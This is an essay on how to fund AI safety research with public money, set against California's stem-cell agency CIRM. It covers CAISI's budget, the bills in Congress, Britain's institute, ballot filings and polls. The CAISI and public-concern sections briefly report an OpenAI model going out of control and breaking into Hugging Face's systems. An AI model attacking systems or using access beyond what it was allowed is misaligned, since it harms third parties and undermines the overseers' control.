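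These studies measure where scientists work, so they cannot show whether the country produced more research. If a scientist moves from Boston to San Diego and publishes as much as before, California's share of the research rises but patients gain nothing. California's taxpayers may still be satisfied, since the campaign also promised them a biotechnology industry.

### What the funding gap turned out to be

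From 2007 onward, the six states together spent more each year on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government did, according to *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research*. But Levine analyzed individual grants and found that little of the states' stem-cell research was clearly ineligible for federal money, which bears on the argument that had won the state funding. Many scientists had good reasons to keep using the older cell lines, since other laboratories had already studied them and making new ones took time.

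This weakens the claim that states were mainly paying for research that federal rules barred NIH from funding. But the states filled a gap left by low NIH spending as well as by those rules, since a project that NIH could legally fund might still fail to get a grant. Levine also counted only research that was *clearly* ineligible, so the true share may have been higher.

How long state funding should last depends partly on whether a rule or low spending caused the funding gap. A gap caused by a rule ends when the rule does, but one caused by low spending may continue for years afterward, and nobody can say exactly when it has closed. Proposition 71's priority for underfunded research covers both cases, but the campaign could more easily blame the rule in its advertisements.

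By the time CIRM had its first approved therapy, Kresladi, the program had moved far from the original dispute. The treatment corrects a child's own blood-forming cells and destroys no embryo. Bush's policy never restricted such research, and the bishops who opposed Proposition 71 would have had no religious reason to reject it.

State money also changed what scientists chose to study, or at least how they described it. Levine did not know whether the researchers drawn into the field were committed to stem cells or were "relating their work to stem cells now simply to be eligible." A funder that pays for only one subject will have some applicants who relate their work to it just to qualify, and some of them may do excellent work.

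### Who decided on the grants

By late 2010, CIRM had committed about $1.1 billion, of which $930 million, or about 85 percent, went to institutions with faculty or administrators on its board. Stanford had received nearly $176 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State's stem cell agency seeks more time, money*. In 2009 the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, suggested a smaller board and warned that criticism of the board as "an insider's club" was undermining the agency's legitimacy.

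The 85 percent figure looks worse than it is, because the board had seats for most of California's leading medical schools, and almost any competition on scientific merit would have given those schools most of the money. Robert Fellmeth of the University of San Diego thought that barring members from voting on grants to their own employers was not enough, because members who regularly judge one another's institutions learn to defer to each other. The spending totals cannot show whether such deference affected the awards. A better test would compare how often applicants with the same score won grants, depending on whether their institution had a board member.

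In 2012 the Institute of Medicine reviewed CIRM and, like the Little Hoover Commission, recommended a smaller board with fewer conflicts of interest. In response, CIRM had board members from institutions eligible for grants stop voting on individual awards from 2013. But the board stayed at 29 members until Proposition 14 enlarged it to 35. Klein said the extra seats were needed to represent more regions and kinds of expertise.

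The new voting rule reduced one problem, but it could leave decisions to a minority of a board designed to represent the whole field. In September 2026, only 11 of the 35 members could vote on a $12 million proposal from Stanford to treat Fanconi anemia, a rare inherited disease, before birth. They rejected it nine to one, with one abstention, according to Jensen's *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (2026).

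Scientific reviewers gave Stanford's Fanconi proposal 90 points out of 100. In earlier years that score would almost certainly have secured funding, because the board rarely overturned a favorable review. Under priorities adopted after 2024, CIRM's staff also consider how many patients a treatment could reach and whether anyone will pay for its later development. They doubted the proposal on both counts. Jensen (2026) reported in *A California Question* that some scientists complain the new priorities push aside "good science".

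The staff's approach is defensible for an agency that must show results before its money runs out. Reviewers who score one application at a time are not asked whether the grants make sense together. But considering the number of patients would also have counted against Kresladi, which treats a disease that affects about one person in a million. CIRM has since set up a separate program for rare diseases.

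Other checks on CIRM have worked better. Accountants audit it every year, the state controller reviews their findings, and outside consultants examine its performance every three years. CIRM says the latest performance audit, completed in 2024, had no significant findings. Proposition 14 also limits overhead, leaving about 89 percent of the bond for grants. These checks can catch waste and broken rules, but they cannot show whether the board should fund a stroke treatment or an epilepsy treatment.

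### Riordan's objections, two decades later

Donna Gerardi Riordan argued in 2008 that popular votes were a bad way to fund science. She thought Proposition 71 had needlessly antagonized the legislators it bypassed and had given lasting power to the patient advocates who happened to be involved early. She also thought it had divided research along state lines and led the public to expect treatments within ten years, a timeline she called impossibly short.

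Her objection about power holds up fairly well. Advocates on the board served terms of six or eight years, while a disease group without a seat could do little more than speak at public meetings. But not all advocates defended the agency. Sheehy, who sat on the board as an advocate for AIDS patients, became one of its most persistent critics.

She was also right that the measure led to duplication. CIRM spent about $270 million on new laboratories, partly so that scientists could work without federally funded equipment. Obama relaxed the federal rules in 2009, before many of the buildings had been in use for long. Klein defended the laboratories as "safe harbors" in case a later administration tightened the rules again, which now seems more likely than it did in 2010.

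Riordan's prediction about stability has proved the least accurate. She wrote that basic science depends too much on steady funding to be exposed to the "transitory whims" of voters, but since 2025 CIRM's money has been steadier than the federal money she preferred. Neither the federal nor the state government could easily cut or redirect it, and CIRM approved its record budget while other California scientists were losing grants. Capitol Weekly credited this to the 2004 ballot measure that created CIRM.

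A state agency can protect its own grants from federal cuts, but it cannot replace federal funding. The cuts sent more scientists to CIRM than it could support. In one round in 2025, 24 of 327 applicants won awards, or about 7 percent. CIRM has only about 67 staff and a limited supply of outside reviewers, so it now screens applications before full review.

CIRM's security is also temporary, although it faces voters only once every decade or so. It has about $3 billion left, which it expects to award over six years, and it will then need another vote. Zimmer reported in *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency* that the last one, in 2020, passed with only 51 percent.

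### Hype and public trust

Riordan's most serious warning was that disappointed voters would lose confidence in scientists. Jeanne Loring, a stem-cell researcher whose work CIRM had largely funded, agreed in 2019 that the agency had raised hopes too high. She also pointed to more than 700 businesses selling unproven stem-cell treatments, some of which had blinded patients. CIRM did not create these businesses and has supported efforts to close them, but patients who have heard for years that stem cells save lives are probably easier to deceive.

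Trinh and Turner blame exaggeration on the way scientists compete. Researchers need grants and prominent papers to keep their jobs, and universities reward them for attention more than for caution. Journalists often repeat claims that began in a university's press release. A ballot campaign adds a stronger incentive to exaggerate, because it has one chance to win and its advertising staff will have moved on before anyone can check the promises.

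Trinh and Turner think that exaggeration can damage scientists' credibility, but acknowledge that other researchers see little evidence that it lowers public trust. California's votes don't settle the question. Support for CIRM's bonds fell between 2004 and 2020, which fits Riordan's warning but had other possible causes. In 2026 Californians approved an even larger bond for immunology after another campaign that promised to save lives, so any loss of public patience caused by the first campaign was temporary.

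### Protecting the money without protecting the board

CIRM's defenders and critics often talk about different parts of Proposition 71. The guaranteed bond money kept grants going when other funding failed. But the measure also fixed the board's membership and required a 70 percent vote in each house to change it, which preserved a structure that two outside reviews had criticized. A future measure could guarantee the money and let legislators change the board by a simple majority.

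Klein would have had a reason to refuse to let the legislature control the board's makeup, because a legislature that opposed the research could fill the board with people who would approve nothing, and the guaranteed money would sit unused. As a compromise, the measure could have fixed a few principles, such as outside scientific review and a majority of members with no ties to applicants, and left the number and distribution of seats to ordinary law. The 2004 campaign might then have lost some support among the universities and patient groups it promised seats.

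## Public money for AI safety research so far

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended (alignment). Others study what happens inside a model (interpretability), test what it can do, or monitor it while it is in use. No federal rule stops American agencies from funding this research, so supporters complain that agencies neglect it.

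### Who pays

AI companies probably spend the most on safety research, because they employ large research teams and own the computers. They don't usually report this spending separately, and some safety work also makes their products more useful, so any total depends on what counts as safety research. For example, a company with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing would spend $100 million a year.

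Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Rough estimates put total spending outside the companies at somewhat more than $100 million in 2024. The field has grown since, so the current figure is probably higher.

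Companies have the best access to the most advanced models, and they decide what outsiders can see. They can limit the access they give independent evaluators, or stop using those evaluators, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has worried that advanced AI research might eventually happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Public money could pay for research that companies have no reason to do or publish.

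### CAISI's budget

The main federal office for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and foreign AI. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the bills and budget documents call it CAISI.

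CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI.

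That was about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. In the same law, Congress set aside $663 million of NIST's money for projects that individual members had requested.

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $28 million because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most CAISI could receive from the fiscal 2026 appropriation |
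| $11 million | The starting point for NIST's fiscal 2027 request |
| $15 million | The fiscal 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $28 million | The same request in a NIST presentation |

The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI. It is a fair estimate of what the center could spend in 2026, but the loan was temporary. The $28 million figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which seems to add a $17 million increase for all of NIST's AI work to CAISI's base, although about $1 million of that increase was for inflation and other adjustments.

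President Trump's request would more than double CAISI's budget in a year when he wanted to cut NIST as a whole by 54 percent. NIST's budget submission listed 13 decreases, one termination and a single increase, for CAISI. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so his administration can evidently support testing AI without accepting the most alarming reason for it. NIST justified the increase as a way to find security threats, examine Chinese models and help American companies dominate the market.

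Congress has not agreed to the increase. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill provides $725 million for NIST's laboratory programs, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate's version provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists no separate figure for CAISI.

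In late November, Congress still had not settled spending totals for fiscal 2027, which began in October, and another shutdown deadline was approaching (Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's spending, so CAISI was probably still operating on about $10 million a year.

CAISI had problems with leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By November the head of NIST was also running the center, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference in the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money. A larger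 appropriation would do little for outside researchers if the center kept its results secret.

### Testing is different from open research

CAISI mostly tests AI models and develops standards. NIST (2026) described four kinds of testing:

- general abilities, such as mathematics and software engineering
- dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology
- new Chinese models
- how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, resist attacks

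An evaluator can find that a model helps people make a biological weapon without knowing how to build a model that doesn't. Tests can show where research is needed, and designing a good test is itself a research problem. But CAISI's staff choose what to test, whereas scientists applying for open research grants, such as most of those from NIH and CIRM, propose their own questions and normally publish the results.

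Little of the requested increase for CAISI would go to outside scientists. NIST planned to spend $829,000 of the $16.05 million, or about 5 percent, on grants and another $3 million on research contracts. Pay and benefits for new staff would take about $5 million. The request would create 34 positions, including AI evaluators and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST promised to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

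Even IFP's more ambitious plan would spend little on grants. IFP estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the president's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version. Contracts and grants together would account for about $7 million of the $84 million.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the more natural source of open grants, since it is the largest federal funder of university computer science. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. That was slightly more than CAISI's yearly appropriation, but covered a single round of awards.

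NSF spends far more on AI in general. Its fiscal 2027 request included $655 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Most AI research aims to make systems more capable or to use them in other sciences, so this figure is not a measure of safety funding. Congress also gave NSF $30 million in fiscal 2026 for a pilot program that lends researchers computing power and data. All AI researchers can apply, including those who work on safety.

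The president asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to $4.0 billion, and NSF estimated that the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18 to 7 percent. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate bill would provide $8.8 billion. Safety researchers would therefore gain far more if Congress adopted the Senate's figure than if CAISI got its extra $829,000 for grants, provided NSF's reviewers approved their proposals.

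### Bills that would enlarge CAISI

A bill that authorizes money for CAISI only permits Congress to provide it later, in an appropriation. Congress authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, more than twice what either chamber's spending bill would provide. CAISI, by contrast, has received appropriations since fiscal 2024 even though no law authorizes it by name. Authorization would still protect the center, because a commerce secretary could not simply abolish an office required by law.

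| Bill | Money authorized for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | $100 million a year for three years | Published for comment |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year for six years | Approved by committee 29 to 0 in June 2026 |
| Frontier Act | – | Introduced in July 2026 |

The most generous of the three was a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published it in early June to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The $100 million a year was one provision in nearly 270 pages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also covers subjects far from safety research, such as layoff notices and labor statistics. It would create places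 where companies and government laboratories could test AI systems together, and set up several grants and prizes.

Three weeks later, the House Science Committee voted on Obernolte's narrower bill, which would write CAISI into law but authorize only $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill.

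The unanimous vote therefore shows that CAISI had support in both parties, but not that either party had agreed to pay for a much larger center. According to the House Science Committee, the members also added to CAISI's duties by approving amendments on interpretability research, standards for AI agents, and assessing how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. If its budget stays the same, CAISI might have to do each of its duties less well.

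In July, a month after the vote, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was, and repeated that the center would need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The highest salary in NIST's staffing plan was $169,279.

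On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the Frontier Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a mainly regulatory bill. Large AI developers would have to undergo audits, and a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to carry them out. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The audits might create a market for safety testing, but they would not fund open research.

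A separate Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would let CAISI develop voluntary standards and would set up test sites and a prize competition. Two senators from each party reintroduced it in February 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. A committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but that version never became law.

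In mid-September, with one week left before the House's election break, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. None of these bills appears to have become law since. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won the House in November, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment. The larger figure therefore has a reasonable chance of returning, though the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

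### Who asked for the money

The campaign for CAISI has come mostly from policy groups in Washington. In an April 2026 letter, 26 organizations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee for more money for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signers included safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two universities, the software company Workday and a software industry trade association.

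The organizations argued that testing and standards would help the United States keep its lead in AI and increase public trust in the technology. They mentioned protecting people from harm but not human extinction, which worries some of them most. This was probably sensible, because a legislator who thinks fears of extinction are absurd can still want reliable tests, and the president's budget used much the same arguments. But the letter asked for an increase without naming a sum, so even a small increase would have met the request.

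IFP named a sum of $84 million, which it compared with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It argued that new AI models had become much better at hacking, and that officials had been unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. IFP also suggested ways to find money without waiting for Congress, since NIST's leaders can move some of the agency's laboratory money between programs. That may be hard, because the fiscal 2026 statement capped CAISI's share at $10 million and the law requires the appropriations committees' approval for many transfers.

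Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also supported the center. In a letter copied to the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and homeland security, Budd (2026) wrote that more CAISI research would strengthen American competitiveness. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money. A company might want trustworthy public tests because customers value them, or because it prefers voluntary federal testing to stricter laws. OpenAI's support is useful to CAISI, but legislators should be wary of letting companies shape the tests used on their own models.

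Nobody seems to have organized a campaign against CAISI's budget. The center's supporters had sympathetic legislators in both parties, the president's science adviser and an alarming incident in the news, but by November its budget was still $10 million a year. That suggests their main difficulty was getting appropriators to treat the subject as urgent while arguing over much larger sums.

### Britain's larger program

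Britain spends far more on this work than the United States. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a task force on advanced AI. Its leader, the investor Ian Hogarth, had just published a newspaper essay warning about the race to build superhuman AI. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November. Sunak's Conservatives lost power in 2024, but the Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

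The institute has put its budget at £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. That roughly fits the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The federal budget is only about four times Britain's, so the United States would have to spend roughly $350 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. IFP calculated $850 million, which looks much too high.

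Like CAISI, the British institute tests new models, but it also has a large research staff and funds outside research. Its main grant program for alignment is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, and the first round had funded 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other companies, charities and the Canadian government also support the project, so only part of the £27 million is British public money.

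The Alignment Project resembles CIRM's grants more closely than CAISI's work does, because outside researchers propose the projects. But its whole fund is about $36 million, while CIRM's board approved a research budget of $662 million for a single year. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed £59 million in 2024 to a program on AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically.

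A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can normally get his budget passed, so Hogarth and other advocates had to persuade a handful of ministers and officials. Nobody collected signatures or bought advertisements. Texas's ibogaine supporters won their money in a similar way, by convincing a few legislative leaders. It also helped that Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, since a prime minister with other interests could have ignored the same advocates. In November 2023 he held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which gave his government a reason to have something to announce.

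Canada set up an institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, some of it for outside research. Australia announced an institute in late 2025 with A$29.9 million. As in Britain, both governments made these decisions without a public vote.

### California's ballot filings

Several people and organizations tried to put AI measures on California's ballot for November 2026. None of the measures was mainly about funding research.

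The most ambitious proposal would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. Companies building the most advanced systems would have had to register, submit plans for preventing harm, and notify the commission before making their systems more capable. The commission could have delayed these upgrades in some cases and fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue for certain violations.

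The measure would have set up a California AI Safety Fund. The fund's only purpose was to administer the measure, not to pay for research, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). Its money would have come from registration fees, penalties and a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue. A company with $4 billion in California revenue could have owed $20 million a year, twice CAISI's appropriation. The state could have lent the commission up to $10 million to get started, repayable with interest.

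The Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Some of this would have paid for technical experts, audits and the certification of independent evaluators. Safety testers might have found more work, but university scientists could not have applied to the commission for grants to study alignment.

Alexander Oldham filed the measure on December 1, 2025. State officials cleared it for signature collection on February 5, 2026, and it was withdrawn three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. It would have needed 546,651 valid signatures.

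The child-safety measures had much richer sponsors. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, filed one that would have banned children from using some AI chatbots. It did so in the fall of 2025, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill. In December, OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Critics called this a maneuver to block stronger rules, because if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect.

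The two sponsors merged their measures in January 2026. CalMatters reported that the combined measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, and stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Independent auditors would have looked for risks to children and reported them to the state attorney general. The measure's main provisions did not include a research fund. Companies would have had to pay for compliance, and the audits would have covered only a small part of what safety researchers study.

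State Senator Steve Padilla welcomed the compromise but wanted legislators to handle the subject. The measure would have amended the state constitution, which he said would make the rules too hard to update. Proposition 71's critics had made the same complaint about CIRM, and the problem is more serious for a technology that changes every few months. Later in 2026, the sponsors appear to have dropped the ballot campaign to seek a law from the legislature.

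Two other filings concerned nonprofits that convert into businesses, as OpenAI had planned to do. They would have created a commission that could shut down AI models and hold competitions for ideas on how AI could help humanity. The competitions were the closest any of these filings came to funding new work, but they were not specifically about safety. Neither measure appears to have reached the ballot.

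Most initiatives filed in California fail. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, counted 2,152 filed since 1911. Only 19 percent collected enough signatures, and voters passed 35 percent of those, so about one filing in 15 became law. California also lets sponsors withdraw a measure before the election, so a filing can serve mainly as a threat to make legislators or a rival negotiate. The failure of the AI filings is therefore weak evidence of how Californians would have voted.

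### Federal limits on state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for legal challenges to state AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order suggested leaving lawful child-safety rules to the states, so the measures from Common Sense Media and OpenAI were less likely to be challenged than the AI Safety Commission. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, but a lawsuit can delay one, as CIRM's opponents showed.

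Congress could go further and override (preempt) the state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models. States could still have applied general laws to AI companies and regulated models after their release. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that 50 different sets of rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

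The draft would probably have blocked the core of Oldham's measure, because his commission could have delayed a company's work on a new model. The draft's reported terms would not stop a state from making research grants, since paying scientists does not regulate a company. But a state that tried to finance those grants with a special charge on AI developers might face a lawsuit.

Preemption also complicates efforts to expand CAISI. When Obernolte and Trahan combined the two in one draft bill, anyone who wanted states to keep their powers had a reason to oppose a bill with $100 million a year for safety testing. Obernolte's separate CAISI bill avoided that dispute and passed its committee unanimously, but with a fifth of the money.

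## Whether the same routes could fund AI safety research

Nobody has yet asked American voters to pay for AI safety research. Most of them worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but they might not vote to fund research on its safety.

### Concern, regulation and money

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast". But Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans still cared more about inflation and the economy than about AI.

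Support for regulation is just as broad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65 percent of respondents thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and only 8 percent "too much". Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that voters chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation by 80 percent to 19. Respondents would not pay directly for such rules, because the companies would have to comply with them.

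The results also depend on the wording. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 84 percent of likely voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it (*AI Toplines*, 2026). But only 59 percent of the same voters supported government safety testing of AI models after reading arguments on both sides. The lower figure is a better guide to a campaign, because voters would also hear from opponents.

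The closest evidence on research money is even weaker. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether they supported "federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence". About 46.5 percent did, 32.2 percent did not, and the rest took neither side. Industry funding had the support of 52.1 percent.

The question covered all AI research, and people who fear AI may oppose research that makes it more powerful but support research that makes it safer. On the other hand, the question did not mention a cost. Klaus and colleagues note that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no. If everyone without an opinion did so, the measure would get 46.5 percent, slightly less than New Jersey's stem-cell bond got when it failed. None of these polls asked whether people would pay for AI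 safety research. A sponsor should poll on this before collecting signatures, with a question that states the size of the bond and the yearly repayment.

### A funding gap without a ban

AI safety research faces no restriction like Bush's stem-cell policy, so its supporters have to show that it is neglected. They can point to election spending for comparison. Two rival political groups, both backed largely by technology money, spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is nearly 12 times CAISI's yearly budget. A campaign can also win without a ban to oppose, as when Texans approved billions of dollars for cancer research that no rule had blocked.

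Voters could reasonably ask why they should pay for research that AI companies already do. There is also no obvious politician to blame, since President Trump asked Congress for more money for CAISI. And an agency that funds little safety research may have received few good proposals.

The gap is probably real, but lobbying is a better way to address it than a ballot campaign. The National Science Foundation can fund safety research, so a soft earmark urging it to invite proposals might be enough to produce grants. Similar earmarks seem to have worked at NIH for rare diseases. Advocates would then have to convince a few congressional staff, rather than millions of voters, that the field was neglected.

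### Beneficiaries who cannot be named

Klein's campaign featured Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, in its advertisements. A campaign for AI safety research would find it hard to choose someone, because everyone would benefit from preventing an AI disaster, and if the research succeeds, nobody can say whose life it saved.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

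The incidents of 2026 may have made the larger danger easier to imagine. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as WLRN reported. But the break-in hit a software company, which will not persuade many voters. Americans are also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), according to Quinnipiac University.

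Parents whose children came to harm after talking to chatbots are more like the patients who campaigned for stem cell research. A campaign could feature them honestly if it planned to fund research on how chatbots affect children. If it used their stories to win money for research on whether models hide their goals, it would oversell that research, as Proposition 71's supporters did when they promised cures.

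Voters in Zurich, however, have paid to help people far away. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help others, launched a ballot initiative to raise the city's foreign aid from about $3 million to $87 million a year. City councilors and influential charities thought this was far too much. In *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*, the organizer put the initiative's chance of passing at less than 1 percent.

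The foundation had enough signatures to force a vote, so it could bargain. It agreed to withdraw the initiative, and the council wrote its own proposal for $5 million to $17 million a year, to be spent taking evidence of effectiveness into account. In November 2019, 69.7 percent of voters approved it. The organizer expected the budget to rise to about $8 million. The effort cost about $220,000, roughly nine-tenths of which was the value of staff and volunteer time.

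An extra $5 million a year is about $12 for each of Zurich's roughly 430,000 residents, which is more than a token gift to strangers. But Zurich was an easy place to try it. The city leans left, it already had an aid program, and only the right-wing parties opposed the proposal. Voters are also familiar with poverty. The foundation's animal-rights project launched initiatives for other beneficiaries who cannot vote, and they did much worse. A Swiss ban on factory farming got 37 percent of the vote, and basic rights for primates got 25.3 percent.

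The foundation won only about 6 percent of the increase it had asked for. An AI campaign in California could use the same tactic, since sponsors there can also withdraw an initiative. The campaign would also need people to monitor how the money was spent. The Zurich organizers had moved on to other work by the time of the vote and had little time for this.

### Sponsors and their opponents

Groups that want stricter AI regulation have plenty of money for a campaign. One of them, Public First, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, enough to put seven initiatives on California's ballot. A related committee, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

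AI safety has rich supporters but has so far lacked a committed sponsor like Klein. Its donors have spent their political money on candidates and regulation, not on a research measure. Poornima Ramarao, whose son had worked at OpenAI and died in 2024, had a personal reason to file an AI measure, as Klein did with stem cells. But she lacked his money, and her campaign's website asked Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for support, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

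Money from an AI company might also hurt a campaign. In a poll reported in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such money. One of the groups behind the poll campaigns for strong AI regulation, and the question was about candidates, not bonds. Still, if Anthropic funded a campaign for a research bond, opponents could say that a rich company wanted taxpayers to pay for its safety work.

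Leading the Future, the industry's main political group, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). An affiliated nonprofit opposes state regulation of AI and wants Congress to override it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Both positions concern regulation rather than research funding, and OpenAI has asked for a larger CAISI budget. A measure that only funded grants might therefore face no organized opposition.

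That could change if the measure taxed AI companies or forced them to open their models to researchers. Meta alone has announced $65 million for state politics. The companies could campaign against the measure without defending AI in public. Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about the economy and immigration, and an advertisement against a research bond could focus only on debt.

A company could also file a rival measure. OpenAI did this when Common Sense Media proposed rules on chatbots for children, Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*. A rival research fund might give company scientists control of the grants.

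The industry is divided, however. In June, Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Many OpenAI employees were angry, and Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation. Bores lost even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

### What each route would cost

Initiative campaigns in California spent an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia. An ordinary law needed 546,651 signatures to reach the 2026 ballot, so qualifying an AI research measure would have cost about $8.2 million. The requirement is 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so it will change after the November 2026 election. A constitutional amendment, such as the one that protected CIRM's money, needs 8 percent, which would have cost about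 $13.2 million at the same price per signature.

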